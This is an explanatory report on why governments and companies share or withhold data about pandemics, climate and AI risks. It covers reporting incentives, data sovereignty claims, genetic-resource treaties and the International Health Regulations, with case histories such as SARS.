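# Sharing data across borders to govern global catastrophic risks: pandemics, climate change and AI

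## Which data have to cross borders, and why do states hold them back?

A global catastrophic risk is a risk of harm severe enough to damage human welfare across the world. Pandemics, climate change and advanced artificial intelligence (AI) all carry such risks. The first evidence of danger is often held in one country or company, while the harm can reach everyone. To prevent or contain a catastrophe, governments therefore depend on information that others collect. Some of it crosses borders through treaties, international agencies and informal networks, but some arrives late or is never shared.

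Definitions of global catastrophic risk differ on how severe the harm must be. Title 6 of the U.S. Code covers events that would "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale", and its examples include severe pandemics, sudden climate change and emerging technologies. Rhodes and Kemp (2024), in *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance*, use a stricter test, the loss of at least a tenth of the world's population, which COVID-19 came nowhere near. The looser definition is more useful for data sharing because countries have to share warnings before anyone knows how large an event will become. The first cluster of cases in an outbreak that kills dozens can look much like that in one that kills millions. Rhodes and Kemp also found no central body with the power to coordinate responses to these risks or to foresee them, so the rules on sharing data have developed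 hazard by hazard.

### Four kinds of data

Air pressure is an example of a continuous measurement. Weather stations record it around the clock, and forecasters need readings from many countries at once because weather systems cross borders. National weather services hold most ground readings, while space agencies and some private firms hold satellite readings. The readings are useful mainly when forecasters have thousands of them, on time and in a common format.

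When a new influenza virus appears, a hospital or public laboratory may hold a physical sample, such as a swab containing the virus, and the virus's genetic sequence, the recorded order of its genetic letters. Laboratories use up a sample as they study it, and shipping one requires permits and refrigeration, whereas a sequence can be emailed and copied without limit. Companies can develop vaccines from either, which gives the holder something to bargain with.

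Another kind of data is reports of events, such as a clinic's report of a cluster of unexplained pneumonia or an engineer's report of an AI incident, in which an AI system has caused or contributed to harm. These reports start with people on the spot and usually pass through several layers before a government tells the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations' health agency, or another state. They are short and easy to send, but governments have more reason to fear sending them than any other data.

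Assessments are judgements about a danger, such as the results of tests on whether an AI model can help a novice make a biological weapon. A test score alone is of limited use to a foreign government, which also needs to know what the testers asked, how hard they tried to draw out the model's abilities and which version they tested.

Public bodies hold much of the important data on outbreaks and weather, but companies hold nearly all of the important data on AI, including test results, incident logs and the models themselves. Information about a dangerous AI system therefore has to pass from the company to its own government and then to other governments, and it can be held up at either step. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that regulators cannot independently find out which systems a developer runs internally, what those systems can do or how staff use them.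 Regulators need facts such as training compute and capabilities to show that a law covers a developer, the paper explains, but they have no authority to demand those facts until they have shown it. New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to disclose a critical safety incident and California's SB 53 gives them 15 days, but neither deadline helps much if nobody outside the company knows about the incident.

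### Why the supply falls short

Economists call something a public good when one person's use doesn't leave less for others and no one can exclude others from the benefit. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) gives a stable climate and the eradication of a disease as international examples. A published outbreak warning is also a public good, because many governments can act on it without making it less useful to others.

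A government can, however, keep everyone else from using a warning it has not published. The economist Scott Barrett therefore classes disease surveillance as a global public good only "if reported", in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Infectious Disease* (2006). Even close surveillance can leave other countries no safer if the state does not share what it learns.

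A state that reports an outbreak bears most of the cost, while other countries get most of the benefit. When Peru reported cholera in 1991, its South American neighbours immediately banned Peruvian food. Malani and Laxminarayan (2007), in *Incentives for surveillance and reporting of infectious disease outbreaks*, estimate that Peru lost $790 million in food sales and tourism, far more than the epidemic cost it in health and productivity. Barrett notes that importing countries may also have a motive to overreact, because a health scare gives them an excuse for trade barriers that benefit them. Lencucha and Bandara (2021), in *Trust, risk, and the challenge of information sharing during a health emergency*, describe how even Kenya, far from the Ebola outbreak in West Africa, lost visitors who feared infection. They add that countries dependent on tourism may press a neighbour to play an outbreak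 down.

AI companies face a version of the same problem. Blomquist and colleagues argue that a safety measure burdens the company that adopts it but also protects people who contributed nothing, so every company and country is somewhat tempted to wait for others to act. Warnings can also prompt rivals to speed up, a risk with no close parallel in public health. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models an AI laboratory that can publish verified evidence of a dangerous capability. The warning helps defenders prepare, but it also gives a competitor some indication of how far the laboratory's research has got, and the competitor may accelerate its own work in response. In the model, this response hurts advanced laboratories more, so they withhold reports more often, even though they presumably have the most worth reporting.

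Some shared goods depend on the sum of all contributions, as when each extra weather station slightly improves a forecast. Others depend on the poorest performer, and economists call these weakest-link goods. Barrett's example is eradication, which succeeds only if every country harbouring a disease gets rid of it. In 2003 the Nigerian state of Kano declined to take part in a national polio immunization programme, and that same year nine countries that had been free of polio imported the virus from Nigeria. Outbreak warning is similar when the outbreak starts in a country that does not report it, because prompt reporting by every other state cannot provide warning in the early days. It is not a perfect match, since failing to report does no damage in a year with nothing to report, and other states may detect the infection at their own borders.

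Public goods are not always undersupplied, because a country that gains enough from one may pay for all of it and let others benefit. In 2006 Barrett gave the example of the American Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which often investigated unusual outbreaks abroad because the United States was better off doing so than leaving the work undone. This approach can provide laboratories and expertise, but it works less well for information that only another country's health ministry has.

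### A model of the decision to report

Suppose a government is deciding whether to report a dangerous event on its territory that nobody abroad knows about yet. If it reports, it loses trade worth L and receives help worth h, for a net loss of L − h. If it stays silent, the event comes to light anyway with probability q, and the government then loses the same trade plus a penalty R for having hidden the event, which might be formal punishment or just lost trust. Otherwise it loses nothing, so the expected loss from silence is q(L + R).

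The government reports when L − h is smaller than q(L + R). Rearranged, the condition is:

h + qR > (1 − q)L

The left side is the benefit of reporting, which is the help plus the penalty the government can expect to avoid. The right side is the trade loss it can expect to escape by keeping quiet. The units below are arbitrary, so only the relative sizes of the values matter.

| Case | L | h | R | q | h + qR | (1 − q)L | Decision |
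|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 10 | 20 | 0.2 | 14 | 80 | Stays silent |
| Exposure likely | 100 | 10 | 20 | 0.9 | 28 | 10 | Reports |
| Generous help | 100 | 80 | 20 | 0.2 | 84 | 80 | Reports |

At the starting values, the decision isn't close. Reversing it by changing a single number would require q above 0.75, h above 76, or a trade loss L below 17.5. Tougher punishment has little effect because the chance of exposure is only one in five, so R would have to exceed 350, more than three times the trade loss. Punishment on that scale seems implausible, and Malani and Laxminarayan assume in their model that nobody would impose sanctions on a country already in the middle of a full epidemic.

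The condition leaves out the harm to other countries, so a government in the first row stays silent whether the outbreak would cost the rest of the world 50 or 50,000. This illustrates the public-good problem, which can arise without malice or incompetence. Lencucha and Bandara likewise argue that withholding data can be a rational response to risk for real governments, which explains the behaviour but does not excuse it.

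Malani and Laxminarayan built a fuller version with three players: a country that may suffer an outbreak, its trading partners, and WHO. In their basic model, a country reports if the sanctions it expects are no larger than (p(0) − p(c)) × y, where p(0) is the chance that the outbreak becomes an epidemic without help, p(c) is the chance with medical assistance c, and y is the loss of life at home. The simple condition above reduces to theirs when q is zero, because the government then reports only if h exceeds L. In their model, h, the value of the help, equals (p(0) − p(c)) × y. If assistance cuts the chance of an epidemic from 30% to 10%, and an epidemic would cause a loss of 400, the help is worth 80.

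### Detection and compensation

Two remedies follow from the table. Outsiders can raise q by improving their chances of discovering the event themselves, or raise h by compensating the country for reporting. Both lead the government to report, but the country loses much more under the first. With q at 0.9, it reports because silence would bring an expected loss of 108, and it still loses 90. With h at 80, it loses 20. Compensation shifts much of the loss to the countries that benefit from the warning, while detection leaves it with the country where the event happened.

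The remedies also help each other. If q is 0.5, help worth a little over 40 is enough, against 76 when q is 0.2.

Independent detection can mean a satellite, a sick traveller who tests positive abroad, or software that scans the news. Lencucha and Bandara discuss Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources, a system WHO started in 2017 to gather outbreak signals from public material. Someone has to check such sources for errors, and a government that tightly controls local information can keep it from reaching them. These sources also do nothing to reduce states' fear of losing trade.

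Better detection can discourage a country from reporting outbreaks, especially when the country itself does the detecting. In Malani and Laxminarayan's 2007 model, when a country improves the tests it runs on its own population, its reports become more convincing, so trading partners respond to them with heavier sanctions. Its silence also becomes more reassuring, so partners relax the precautionary restrictions they might otherwise impose when it reports nothing. Both changes make reporting less attractive relative to silence. More accurate rumours from outside can also discourage reporting, but less strongly, because a credible rumour leads to restrictions even on a country that has reported nothing. Restrictions on silent countries can therefore encourage reporting, because they leave those countries with less to lose by it. The later journal version, *Incentives for reporting infectious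 disease outbreaks*, also concludes that not all sanctions discourage reports.

There is some evidence on compensation from actual behaviour. *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* (Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani, 2014) studied meningitis reports from 54 African countries, where the incentives to report changed twice. After an outbreak during the 1987 Hajj, the pilgrimage to Mecca, Saudi Arabia required pilgrims to be vaccinated and reportedly concentrated on travellers from affected countries, so a government that reported meningitis could expect trouble for its pilgrims. From 1996, an international group supplied subsidized vaccine to countries that could show cases above an epidemic threshold.

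Reporting changed as the model would predict. Under the Saudi rules, an additional 5.0% of countries stopped reporting cases each year, relative to the earlier trend. Once countries that reported cases could get vaccine, the trend turned upwards, by 6.2% a year. Neither policy applied to measles, and measles reports from the same countries showed no comparable breaks. Reporting fell steeply in countries outside the "meningitis belt", the 21 countries historically prone to outbreaks, and much less inside it. A country with a long record of large epidemics would have found it hard to deny having one, so in the model its q was already high.

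Laxminarayan and colleagues caution that observational data cannot prove cause. The vaccine scheme also introduced a standard reporting method, which may explain part of the rise. But they would have expected that method to matter most inside the belt, and the rise was larger outside it. The earlier fall looks weaker when they compare it with measles, but the rise does not. The rise is decent evidence that tying help to reporting works, at least for a disease with a vaccine that governments want.

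Funding compensation raises the public-good problem again, because each beneficiary would rather somebody else paid. Barrett cites a comparison of what 22 wealthy donor states paid towards polio eradication with their estimated fair shares. Seven paid their share or more, nine paid substantially less and six paid nothing. Lencucha and Bandara propose a dedicated fund for countries that report and then suffer from restrictions, but note that the World Bank's existing pandemic facility released money late during COVID-19 and under conditions that some considered too strict. A finance minister deciding whether to admit to an outbreak will discount a promise like that, and the discounted h may be too small to meet the condition for reporting, which the third row of the table meets by only 4 points.

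Paying for reports about AI could backfire. In Ding's model, a larger subsidy produces more warnings but also makes each one more likely to prompt a rival to accelerate. Using a narrower confidential channel alongside public warnings can reduce that acceleration. These results are theoretical and not yet supported by data, but they give reason to doubt that a scheme designed for vaccines would work unchanged for AI.

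### What the model leaves out

The model's largest omission is timing. It offers a single choice between reporting and silence, but real governments also choose when to report. As an outbreak grows, cases turn up abroad and q rises by itself. A government that faces a q of 0.2 in the first week may face 0.9 in the sixth, when the same calculation favours reporting. That would produce late reports more often than permanent secrecy, and with a fast-spreading disease, a delay of weeks loses most of the value of reporting. Losses from exposure may also grow in the meantime, which ought to encourage early reporting, but at the starting values the trade loss after a cover-up would have to exceed 430, over four times the loss from a prompt report, to change the decision.

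The model also treats a state as a single decision-maker. In practice a report starts with a nurse or a district officer, and each person above them makes the same calculation about their own interests, in which L may be a career and h may be nothing. *The barriers and enablers of outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region* (Talwar, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 56 field epidemiologists working in 19 countries and territories. Some 43% said that fear of punishment or blame had a high impact on reporting, and 39% said the same of pressure not to report. One interviewee described a hospital's report of chikungunya, a mosquito-borne disease, that reached the province and went no further. Another had investigated cholera in a tourist town that did not want to declare an outbreak. The sample is small and the respondents volunteered, so the percentages are rough, but the mechanism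 is plausible. If a report has to pass through five officials and each forwards it nine times out of ten, about 59% of reports arrive. An international fund that compensates the national treasury does not offset what these officials personally risk by reporting.

Finally, the model assumes that a government already knows about an outbreak, but many governments do not. Half of the epidemiologists whom Talwar and colleagues surveyed said that a lack of staff had a high impact on reporting, a larger share than for any other barrier. Yet ignorance is partly a choice, since Malani and Laxminarayan show that a country invests less in looking for outbreaks when it has less to gain from reporting them. From abroad, it is hard to tell whether a ministry lacks a working laboratory because it is poor or because it has decided that it would rather not find out.

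## What rights do states claim over data?

A health ministry that detects an outbreak may still claim the right to keep the data to itself. Governments call this data sovereignty, the claim of a state or a people to decide who may collect, hold, move and use data connected with its territory or members. The term covers at least five claims. States assert legal authority over data on their territory, rights over genetic resources, a right to secrecy for national security, and a duty to protect residents' privacy. Indigenous peoples assert authority over data about themselves, sometimes against the same states.

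In *The Future of Data Governance for Development*, Bovarini, Johnson and colleagues (2026) argue that traditional sovereignty, meaning exclusive authority within a border, suits data poorly because data move regardless of borders. They treat each claim as an assertion of authority over an underlying interest, and see clashes between claims more as a coordination problem than as a trade-off between sovereignty and openness. That view may be too hopeful, but separating the interests helps because an objection can defeat one claim without affecting the others.

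### Authority over data on the territory

States govern the people and things inside their borders, and many claim the same authority over data collected or stored there. The best justification is that a state without access to the records of its own hospitals and phone networks will struggle to enforce its laws or manage an epidemic. It may have to request those records from a foreign company that is subject to foreign courts.

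China has one of the strictest regimes. In 2023 Marwala, Fournier-Tombs and Stinckwich (2023), in *Regulating Cross-Border Data Flows*, described a system in which companies needed a security assessment or a certificate before any personal data left the mainland. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, loosened this in March 2024. An exporter's duties now depend mainly on how many people's data it has sent abroad since 1 January:

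| People covered | Ordinary personal data | Sensitive data, including health records |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10,000 | No clearance | Standard contract or certificate |
| 10,000 to 99,999 | No clearance | Security assessment |
| 100,000 to 999,999 | Standard contract or certificate | Security assessment |
| 1 million or more | Security assessment | Security assessment |

Transfers needed to protect someone's life or health in an emergency are exempt. But transferring any amount of "important data" requires an assessment, and these include data whose leak could endanger public health. Regulators could therefore classify outbreak data as important, although since 2024 companies have had to treat data as important only once a regulator tells them to.

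China has separate rules for human genetic resources, meaning cells and tissue that contain human genes and the genetic data derived from them. Foreign organisations may not collect this material in China and can study it only with a Chinese partner. Sending the material abroad requires official approval. Before sending the data abroad, a Chinese institution must notify the authorities and give them a copy, and sequencing data on more than 500 people trigger a security review. In November 2024 China announced an initiative for "efficient, convenient, and secure" data flows, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *Geopolitical fragmentation, the AI race, and global data flows* found the initiative's meaning unclear.

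The main objection is that where data is stored is a poor guide to who has a stake in it. Copies of one file can be stored in three countries, and the US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American courts order an American provider to hand over data it stores abroad. Marwala and colleagues warn that requirements to keep data at home raise costs and split data into regional silos, though they also recommend promoting such requirements. For catastrophic risks, a worse problem is that territorial control lets the government with the most to lose from disclosure decide whether to share the data.

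### Rights over genetic resources

The 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity recognises states' sovereign rights over their natural resources and lets each government decide who gets access to its genetic resources. Its Nagoya Protocol, in force since 2014, sets out the procedure. A researcher who wants a sample must first obtain the country's prior informed consent, unless that country has waived the requirement. The two sides then negotiate mutually agreed terms on what the researcher may do with the sample, who else may receive it and what the country gets in return. The researcher's home state has to check that the sample was lawfully obtained.

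The justification for requiring consent is that companies and collectors long took plants and microbes from poorer countries, made products from them and returned little or nothing. The requirement gives these countries something to bargain with. This justification is weaker for viruses. Nobody wants to conserve them, and they cross borders by themselves, so a company that fails to reach terms with one country may get nearly the same virus from another. Pathogens nonetheless fall under the convention, and Indonesia invoked this kind of right when it stopped sharing flu viruses in 2007. Under the protocol, parties must give "due regard" to health emergencies, but they do not have to waive consent.

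The longest-running dispute is over whether these rights extend to sequence data. The convention defines genetic material as material "containing functional units of heredity", and a computer file contains none. Countries that supply samples respond that the protocol covers research on a resource's genetic composition, which includes sequencing. They add that a laboratory can build some viruses from the sequence alone, so a right that covers only the physical sample is easy to avoid. Health researchers and drug developers want open access, which they consider critical for responding quickly to dangerous pathogens, according to Health Policy Watch's *Biodiversity deal outlines an open access digital sequence information paradigm*.

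Governments reached a compromise without changing the definition. Under the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources* (2024), a decision of its member states, sequences can stay open while companies that profit from them pay into a shared fund, the Cali Fund. The indicative rate is 1% of profits or 0.1% of revenue for companies that exceed two of three thresholds: $20 million in assets, $50 million in sales and $5 million in profit. A company that pays receives a certificate exempting it from further payments under the scheme for that year.

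The decision leaves national access laws in force, so a country can still restrict sequences through legislation or contracts. India secured late amendments that helped developing countries preserve their sovereign rights, according to *COP16 adopts initial modalities for DSI multilateral mechanism with last-minute amendments* (Ramakrishnan, 2024), an account for the advocacy group Third World Network. The scheme also excludes sequences covered by another treaty's benefit-sharing rules. The pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS) system under negotiation at WHO is meant to provide such rules.

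Company payments to the UN biodiversity fund are voluntary, and few companies have paid. The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* (2026) reported that the fund had collected $7,085 from three companies by 20 October 2026, compared with early talk of a billion dollars a year. A think-tank researcher quoted in the article asked why a company would contribute when its competitors do not. The pharmaceutical industry's federation objected that the scheme overlaps with existing law and reflects a misunderstanding of how companies use genetic sequences to discover medicines.

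Governments returned to the subject at their October 2026 conference in Yerevan, where they approved all the major negotiating texts, according to Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026). The conference president's draft decision, the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources*, kept the indicative rates and proposed a working group that would report in 2028. It would also allow early payouts once the fund reaches $150 million, about 21,000 times what it held that month.

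### Secrecy for national security

Nearly every state reserves the right to withhold information for its security, and treaties often protect that right. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, for example, lets a member withhold information if the member considers disclosure "contrary to its essential security interests". Governments have good reason for some secrecy, because a foreign intelligence service could use location and health records to track soldiers or blackmail officials, and no one can take the data back once the service has a copy.

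The United States long opposed controls on data transfers, but in December 2024 the Justice Department issued a rule restricting such transfers on security grounds. The rule took effect in April 2025 and named six "countries of concern": China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. It applies to bulk data about Americans, with lower thresholds for more sensitive data. Data count as bulk if they cover more than 100 people for human genomes, 1,000 for fingerprints and other biometric identifiers, or 10,000 for health or financial records. The same thresholds apply if names are removed or the files are encrypted.

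Americans may not sell such data to these countries or to people and companies closely tied to them. Nor may they make deals that give any of these parties access to bulk genomic data, or to blood and tissue that could yield it. Employment, investment and supplier contracts involving other bulk data are legal if the American side meets federal security requirements. The rule exempts official government business, certain clinical research and transfers under WHO's pandemic influenza framework. Its definition of human genetic data excludes pathogen data found within it, so the rule does not stop an American laboratory from publishing a virus's sequence.

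A state that makes a security claim over data usually decides what the claim covers, and outsiders cannot check that decision without seeing the secret information. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that some scholars doubt the American rule will deliver its intended benefits. A determined rival can steal data or buy them elsewhere. China and the United States now restrict the export of their own people's genomes, China at 500 people and the United States at 100, which must hinder joint research on why some patients get sicker than others.

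### Residents' privacy

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights includes a right to privacy, and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights adds a right to the protection of personal data. A state that claims rights over data on these grounds does so, at least in principle, for its residents' benefit. Someone whose medical record goes abroad may lose the ability to correct it, delete it or sue over its misuse, and a foreign government may read it.

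The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets personal data go freely to countries whose protection the European Commission has found "adequate", meaning essentially equivalent to the EU's. These include Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom. The EU's highest court has twice struck down such findings for the United States, and the current one covers only American companies that sign up to a specific framework. For other recipients, the sender generally needs safeguards, usually standard contract clauses drafted by the Commission. American federal agencies have generally been unable to sign these because they would be exposed to foreign courts.

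If neither route is open, Article 49 allows exceptions. A hospital can send a record with the patient's explicit consent, or to save the life of someone who cannot consent. It can also send one for "important reasons of public interest" if EU law or its member state's law recognises the interest. The regulation's preamble gives contact tracing for contagious diseases as an example. In 2020 the EU's data protection authorities accepted that fighting COVID-19 qualified, but they expected long projects with repeated transfers to put proper safeguards in place. The exception therefore suits emergency responses better than routine surveillance for new outbreaks.

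Critics object less to the principle than to the burden and uncertainty. Adequacy decisions are slow and opaque, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, and national authorities disagree about key concepts in the other routes. A hospital lawyer who is unsure whether an exception applies has reason to refuse, because the hospital may be fined for sending data unlawfully but will seldom be fined for withholding them.

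### Indigenous peoples' claims

The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (2007) recognises their right to control their traditional knowledge and genetic resources. The declaration is not binding, but the Nagoya Protocol requires its parties to take steps to obtain communities' consent in some cases. Individual consent may not be enough, as the case of the Havasupai people of Arizona shows. From 1990, members gave blood to university researchers for what they understood to be a diabetes study. Researchers later used the samples to study schizophrenia and the people's ancestral migrations, and the migration research contradicted the Havasupai's own account of their origins. The university settled for $700,000 in 2010 and returned the samples.

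The CARE principles, which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019, apply this lesson to data. CARE stands for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. Under the principles, an Indigenous people should benefit from data about it and have a say in how the data is used. Researchers should be able to show how their work helps the community, and should weigh possible harm from the community's point of view. This includes harm to the group as a whole. For example, publishing a village's infection rate can stigmatise everyone who lives there, even if no one is named.

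The CARE principles have some official standing. The 2024 decision on sequence data asks databases to remain consistent with open access while "taking into consideration" CARE, but this is a weak obligation. The decision also says that at least half of the Cali Fund should support Indigenous peoples and local communities, where appropriate, which would be about $3,500 at the October 2026 balance. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026) announced operating rules for a permanent body on these communities' role. That body advises on biodiversity in general and has no veto over data.

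The hardest objection to giving a people a say over data is that it may be unclear who decides for them. A people may have several rival authorities, and a member may want her own record shared when the leaders refuse. The same is true of states, but few people conclude from this that states should have no say.

### One virus, three countries

Suppose a clinic in country A swabs a patient with an unknown infection. A laboratory in country B sequences the virus and stores the sequence on a server in country C. Country A is a party to the Nagoya Protocol, and its access law covers viruses. Country B is an EU member, and country C is the United States, which never joined the Convention on Biological Diversity.

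| Step | Claims that bind | Where they conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic in A takes the swab | A's territorial law and patient privacy; CARE asks for the community's agreement if the patient is Indigenous | The patient may agree while the community refuses |
| Clinic sends the swab to B | A's consent and agreed terms; B's duty to check them; GDPR for the patient's details | The outbreak may spread faster than A issues permits |
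| Laboratory in B sequences the virus | The agreed terms; GDPR for anything traceable to the patient | A and B may disagree on whether A's rights extend to the sequence |
| Laboratory uploads the result to C | The agreed terms; EU transfer rules if the entry could identify the patient; C's authority over the server | A's terms may forbid the publication that an open database requires |

The last conflict is the most direct. Under the 2024 decision, databases should ask people who submit sequences to confirm that nothing prohibits sharing them. If A allowed research but not publication, the laboratory cannot truthfully confirm that. It has to break its contract, keep the sequence to itself or go back to A's ministry. Once the sequence is public in C, A can still pursue the laboratory for breach of contract, but it has no claim against C under the Nagoya Protocol.

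Privacy is a smaller obstacle to sharing a virus's genetic sequence, which does not normally identify anyone once all human genetic fragments are removed. The accompanying details can identify a patient, because in an outbreak with three known cases, the date, town and age may be enough. The 2024 decision still asks databases to collect the country of origin and, where appropriate, other details. Epidemiologists need this information most.

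If A were China, its rules on human genetic resources would probably cover the swab because it contains the patient's cells, even if nobody intended to study those cells. If the patient were American and the server Chinese, the US rule would not apply, because it excludes pathogen data and one patient is far below every threshold. The most likely obstacles to sharing a first sequence are therefore A's control of the sample and the terms on which A released it.

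EU law partly addresses the problem of slow permits. When a virus is, or probably is, the cause of an international health emergency, a laboratory can start work and complete the Nagoya paperwork afterwards. The deadline is three months after the laboratory begins using the virus or one month after the threat ends, whichever comes first. But this extra time is available only once someone has recognised the emergency, which often requires the first sample.

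### Should catastrophic risk override these claims?

The case for overriding all five claims can be put as four premises:

1. A global catastrophe would do far more harm than any state or people would suffer by sharing data.
2. Early data from the place where the danger starts can greatly reduce that harm, and often nothing can replace them.
3. No one's rights over data include a right to leave others exposed to grave danger.
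4. Compulsory sharing would actually produce the data.

If all four are true, states and communities should have to hand over the data whatever right they assert.

The first premise is plausible for a real catastrophe, but nobody knows at the start which events will become one, as with outbreak reports. An override would have to apply to many false alarms, and the losses from them would add up. The second premise is true of an outbreak's first cases and a virus's first sequence, but much less true of bulk genomes or years of hospital records, which nobody needs in the first week. Some data are also dangerous to publish, such as a method for making a virus more transmissible.

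International law gives the third premise some support. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for damage to British warships because it had failed to warn them of a minefield in its waters. The case is a precedent for a duty to warn, but it does not easily extend to a duty to hand over samples from which foreign companies can make products.

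Forest & Finance's *Closing statement on the outcomes of CBD COP17* (2026) reflects concern about past extraction. It reproduces a statement in which the CBD Alliance, a network of civil-society groups, warns that the sequence scheme must not become "another route for extracting, digitising and commercialising genetic resources" without consent or fair benefit-sharing. Defenders of the override can answer that this is a complaint about payment, so countries should share the data now and receive their share of the benefits later. The Cali Fund is an early test of that promise, and so far it has $7,085, although users already have the sequences. The fund began operating only in February 2025 and may improve, but its record so far gives a health minister little reason to give up a bargaining position.

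The fourth premise is the weakest because no one can make a state hand over data it never collected. The reporting model starts with a trade loss of 100, a penalty of 20 for concealment, and a one-in-five chance that a hidden outbreak is discovered. This example also assumes that outbreaks start in one year out of ten, early detection is worth 120 to the country's own population, and surveillance costs 5 a year. A government without surveillance still loses trade in one outbreak out of five, an expected loss of 20 per outbreak.

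If the government can conceal what it finds, looking for outbreaks gains it 120 and loses it an expected 24. That leaves it 116 better off per outbreak, or 11.6 a year, so it pays for surveillance and keeps the results secret. If it must publish everything and receives no help, looking leaves it only 40 better off per outbreak, or 4 a year, and it closes the laboratory. If it must publish but receives help worth 80, the gain rises to 12 a year, and it both looks and publishes.

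The numbers are invented, and the result depends on them. If early detection were worth more than 130, the government would keep looking even without help, so the objection is weaker for diseases that are very deadly at home. It is strongest for infections that look mild where they start or mainly threaten other countries. Malani and Laxminarayan's finding that countries look less when they gain less from reporting is consistent with this.

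A narrower override is less open to these objections. It would last for a fixed period and cover only the warning, the virus's sequence and the few patient details needed to interpret them. Compensation would be agreed in advance and enforceable. Bulk genomes and identifiable records would stay under the ordinary rules. Someone would still have to decide when an emergency had begun, and countries that expect to supply the data would have reason to distrust any procedure controlled by the countries that expect to use the data.

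## How do countries warn each other of outbreaks?

Under the International Health Regulations, governments must tell the World Health Organization (WHO) about outbreaks that could threaten other countries, whatever rights they claim over the data. The current Regulations date from 2005 and took effect in 2007. They covered 196 states when the latest amendments came into force, according to WHO's *Amended International Health Regulations enter into force* (2025). The Regulations deal mainly with warnings, while samples and gene sequences mostly come under separate arrangements.

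### From the clinic to WHO

Every state must be able to spot unusual illness locally and pass reports up to the national level. Once an urgent report arrives there, officials have 48 hours to assess it. A single case of smallpox, wild polio, SARS or a new subtype of human influenza always requires notification. For other events, including Ebola and clusters of unexplained illness, Annex 2 of the Regulations sets four questions:

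1. Is the effect on public health serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of spread to other countries?
4. Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

The government must notify WHO if the answer to any two of the questions is yes. The fourth question is awkward for a government that hopes to avoid a trade ban, because expecting a ban counts as a reason to report.

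The government then has 24 hours to notify WHO, under the amended text in WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024). The notification goes through a national office that WHO must be able to reach at any time. *Assessment of Public Health Events through International Health Regulations, United States, 2007–2011* gives the total time limit as 72 hours from detection. The deadlines start only when a report reaches officials who can assess it, so in practice the weeks it spends in a district office don't count. By December 2011, WHO had posted 24 US events on its secure website. Half involved influenza, and the others included contaminated heparin (a blood thinner) and an oil spill.

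After a government notifies WHO of an outbreak, it must keep sending the information it has, including laboratory results and counts of cases and deaths. WHO generally may not share this information with other states until it has declared an emergency, confirmed international spread or found that local control is likely to fail. Confidentiality makes early reporting less risky for a government, since its trading partners don't hear of the outbreak at once, but it also leaves them less time to prepare.

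States must also tell WHO, within 24 hours where practicable, about dangers outside their borders that they discover through imported or exported cases. If a government hides an outbreak, a neighbour may therefore report it.

### Outbreaks that no government has reported

WHO can look for outbreaks without waiting for a notification. Its monitoring system, Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources, collects news stories, official notices and other public posts in many languages. Software removes duplicates and sorts the rest by disease and place, and analysts discard whatever is irrelevant or implausible. Staff in WHO's country offices also follow local media.

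When a signal looks credible, WHO must ask the government concerned to verify it. The government has 24 hours to reply with whatever information is available. WHO can keep its source confidential only where that is "duly justified", which might worry a doctor who is thinking of contacting WHO from a country that punishes leaks.

WHO also offers to help assess the event. If the government declines and the risk is large enough, WHO should share what it knows with other states, taking the government's views into account. The amendments changed "may" to "should" in this rule. WHO still can't fine anyone or send inspectors without consent. The amendments also created a committee of states to oversee implementation, but it can only advise and assist.

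WHO's Director-General can declare a public health emergency of international concern without the affected government's consent. Such an emergency is an extraordinary event that endangers other states through the spread of disease and may need a coordinated response. The Director-General first consults the affected state. If they have not agreed within 48 hours, an Emergency Committee of outside experts advises the Director-General, who then decides. A declaration attracts attention and money, but the accompanying recommendations are not binding.

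### The amendments of 2025

Governments adopted the latest amendments in June 2024, after dropping many of the original proposals, and they took effect on 19 September 2025. The main addition is a higher level of alarm, the pandemic emergency. To qualify, an international emergency must involve a communicable disease and meet four conditions:

- It is spreading widely to and within several states, or is at high risk of doing so.
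- It is exceeding those states' health systems, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It is causing substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It requires rapid, equitable and closely coordinated action across governments and societies.

WHO can therefore act before a pandemic begins. But the Regulations attach few new duties to the higher level, and WHO's new task of helping states get vaccines and other supplies applies at both levels. The higher level would matter more under the planned PABS system, which would tie vaccine supplies to it.

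States had until 19 July 2025 to reject the amendments. The United States, Italy and Israel rejected them, and American officials objected that vague wording could give WHO influence over domestic health policy. Austria lodged a precautionary rejection to give its parliament time to consider the text. Iran, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Slovakia had until March 2026 to decide because they had refused an earlier set of amendments. A state that rejects the amendments remains bound by the older text, which already contains the 24-hour deadline, so the rejections affect outbreak warnings less than their publicity implied.

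### SARS, COVID-19 and Omicron

The first known SARS patient fell ill in Guangdong, in southern China, on 16 November 2002. The Regulations of the time covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever, so no treaty required China to report a new disease. Later that month, a Canadian system that scanned online news picked up a Chinese report of unusual flu, but nobody abroad recognised its importance. China reported 305 cases to WHO on 11 February 2003, 87 days after the first patient fell ill and a day after rumours had reached WHO by email. Later in February, an infected doctor from Guangdong stayed at a hotel in Hong Kong. Other guests carried the virus to Vietnam, Singapore and Canada, and the epidemic killed 774 people in all.

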